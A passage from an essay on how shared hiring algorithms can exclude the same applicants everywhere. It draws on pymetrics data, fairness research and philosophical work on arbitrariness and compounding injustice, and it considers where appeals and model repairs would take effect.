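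The most direct evidence about hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models did not recommend 42 per cent of applicants, and employers are unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

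Ten per cent of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Among people who applied for ten positions, it was 4 per cent, compared with about 0.02 per cent by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison that allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions. They found more people rejected from every position they applied for than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. The result for ten applications is based on only 522 applicants, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. The result for four is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000.

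For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and two colleagues had sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what chance alone would produce. But Kline's team had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and some of the people pymetrics never recommended may not have suited the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how many rejections were mistakes.

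When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would still have to find the right positions. To bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, they would have to apply for about 25 positions, chosen from those that similar applicants had tried. If the models' decisions were independent, ten would be enough. Sending 25 applications is harder for someone who works irregular shifts or has no computer at home.

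The same records contained racial disparities that pooling the positions had hidden. The company's combined figures passed the four-fifths rule, but 10.6 per cent of positions failed it for Black applicants. An auditor could find such a disparity by examining each position separately. But to find the people whom every employer rejects, an auditor would have to link each person's results across employers, and no single employer has the records to do that.

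Replacing the software with people would not necessarily help. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models that diagnose skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models'. However, the overlap between the models was greatest for patients with the darkest skin, while the overlap between the dermatologists did not vary significantly with skin tone. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers also share prejudices, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. But some companies are more prejudiced than others. *Picking on the Same Person* cites research in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant who meets a prejudiced manager at one company may therefore be treated fairly at another.

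### The fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think shared scores are less harmful than the example of the ten employers suggests, because employers have vacancies to fill. If 1,000 people compete for 900 jobs, 100 will be left without a job whether or not employers share a score. An employer whose first choice has already taken another job will hire the next person on the list, so someone rejected by one employer may still be hired by another.

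Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared score excludes more people if every employer keeps a fixed cut-off. Denise's chain has one, since its managers never see applicants who score 60 per cent or less. The chain would be closer to the example of the ten employers if it kept that cut-off while jobs stayed empty, but Hedden and Raghavan would be right about the total if it lowered the cut-off until it had filled every job.

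The total number of jobless people does not determine who goes without work, or for how long. If 100 people were chosen at random to be jobless each year, only one person in 100,000 would be jobless five years running. If the same 100 were jobless every year, all 100 would be. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any good algorithm will change its rankings as people gain credentials or do well at work, and that separate algorithms could also keep leaving out the same people. But someone whom employers keep rejecting has no recent work to be judged on. Long unemployment itself also reduces a person's chance of an interview, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

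### Old records, missing evidence and lost income

A record can link decisions even when employers use different models. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Suppose Denise would do well enough to pass on four days out of five, but plays the games on a bad day. If she played again for each of ten employers, she would almost certainly pass at least once, but with one stored result she could fail at all ten. Letting her play again could be enough to fix this.

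Missing evidence can make a mistake permanent. Denise's chain learns how long people stay only by hiring them. Suppose it hired five people with two-year gaps in their job histories, and only two stayed for six months. The chain estimates that such people have a 40 per cent chance of staying, which is below its cut-off, so it stops hiring them. If their true chance is 70 per cent, a result this bad would still happen about one time in six. The chain would never discover its mistake, because it would hire nobody who could disprove it. If it had overestimated their chance of staying, it would have hired more of them and seen that fewer stayed than it expected.

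Ten chains that each learned from five hires of their own would almost never all make this mistake. If they all used a model based on one chain's five hires, they would all make it one time in six. A vendor that pooled all fifty hires would almost never get an estimate as low as 40 per cent. But about one time in twelve, its estimate would be no higher than the 60 per cent cut-off, and all ten chains would turn these applicants away.

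Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore may be the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. In their simulations, employers with separate information chose better workers over time than employers who shared a single algorithm of similar quality. A shared algorithm that began with everyone's information did better still, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining this information would always be practical. An employer can also explore deliberately by hiring some people it knows little about. But it bears the cost if they leave, while other employers may benefit from what it learns.

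Lost income can make an accurate prediction harmful. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model borrowers whose chance of paying on time, π, rises by k after a payment on time and falls by c × k after a late one. The expected change is:

kπ − ck(1 − π)

This is zero when π equals c/(1 + c). If k is 2 percentage points and c is 3, the break-even point is 75 per cent. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of paying on time gains 0.4 points on average, while one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.4. If the lender reduces c to 2 without changing how it predicts repayment, the break-even point falls to 67 per cent, and the borrower with a 70 per cent chance gains 0.2 points on average.

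Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under some conditions, a single cut-off for all borrowers can narrow the gap between a richer and a poorer group only by harming the richer group without helping the poorer one. Their evidence comes from a model and simulations with American mortgage data, so it does not show how often this happens to workers. But an absence flag could have a similar effect. If a false warning costs Denise a bonus she needed to repair her car, she is more likely to miss a shift, which would make the next flag correct.

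### When repetition becomes a wrong

Suppose one shop's software rejects every CV written in a particular font. The rule is foolish, but applicants can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision like this is not usually a moral problem. It becomes one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same people may then be arbitrarily excluded from a broad range of opportunities. Applicants who used that font could object to this even if they don't belong to a disadvantaged group.

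*Picking on the Same Person* explains the harm using Elizabeth Anderson's idea that members of a just society relate to one another as equals. Being shut out of all work, unlike losing one opportunity, prevents someone from taking part in society as an equal.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since proposed that employers should partly randomise their screening. If each of the ten employers had a person review a random tenth of the applicants it rejected, about 130 of the 200 qualified people whom the shared score excludes everywhere would have at least one application read. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is worth little unless it leads to a job, and that if the number of jobs is fixed, someone else loses out. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance, because some applicants are better qualified. That last objection does not apply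 to these 200 people, who are as qualified as the 800 who got through.

Hellman's argument about compounding injustice covers decisions that are not arbitrary. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023), she distinguishes two ways in which past injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, and better data will help with that. It can also create real differences in people's skills, health or wealth, which accurate data will record. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* gives her example of a woman whose employer pays her less because she is a woman. A lender then refuses her a loan because her income is low. Hellman thinks the earlier injustice gives the lender a reason not to refuse her.

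The idea comes from discrimination law. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) traces it to a 1969 case in which an American court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen explains that, roughly, someone compounds an injustice when the effects of that injustice are part of their reason for further disadvantaging its victims. He thinks Hellman's formulation needs several amendments. One difficulty is that the definition depends on the decision-maker's reasons. Suppose an earlier employer dismissed Denise unjustly, leaving her with a gap in her job history and no money for a car. One shop rejects her because of the gap. Another moves its interviews to a distant office to save rent, and she can't get there. Both shops make the consequences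 of her dismissal worse, but only the first compounds the injustice under this definition.

If Denise lost her job because of an unforeseeable clock fault, later employers who reject her because of that job loss may not be compounding an injustice. Creel and Hellman could still object if that one fault kept her out of ten jobs.

### Where an appeal would have to take effect

Neither framing explains every kind of entrenchment. A fairness metric for a single employer misses the harm of a shared score, but the ethics framing can use a broader standard, for example that a set of hiring systems should not exclude a qualified person everywhere. The power framing helps explain why the mistake lasts, because the vendor's customers are employers and an applicant may not know that a score exists. But if ten vendors independently learned the same mistake from similar data, none of them would control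 the result. That case is closer to structural injustice than to domination because, as Toups and colleagues point out, there may be no single decision-maker who is responsible for such failures or can even see them.

The substitution test also gives different results for different links.

| Link between decisions | Effect of repairing the model | Effect of winning an appeal at the first employer |
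|---|---|---|
| Shared score | Removes the mistake at all ten employers | Helps at one employer, unless the vendor also corrects the score |
| Record that follows the worker | May leave the old record in place | Helps elsewhere only if everyone who holds the record corrects it |
| Missing evidence | Requires evidence the employer does not have | Adds one worker's results to the evidence |
| Lost income | Prevents losses caused by mistakes, but not by accurate flags | Helps if it comes before the money runs out |

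Suppose 100 of the 200 people excluded everywhere appeal to the first employer, and 80 win. Those 80 get past one screen, but the other nine employers will still reject them unless the vendor changes their scores. The remaining 120 are still excluded everywhere. Repairing the shared model would help all 200, including those who didn't know they could appeal.

Winning one appeal would do little about missing evidence. If Denise's chain hired one more person with a two-year gap who stayed, its estimate would rise from 40 to 50 per cent, still below the cut-off. Three such people in a row would have to stay before the estimate passed 60 per cent. An appeal is more likely to prevent entrenchment through lost income, provided it takes place while the worker still has her job.

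When employers share a vendor's score, applicants need a way to challenge the vendor as well as the employer. The applicants suing Eightfold are seeking something like this. But a right to correct false entries would not help someone who really had a two-year gap in employment, even if the gap began with a wrongful dismissal.
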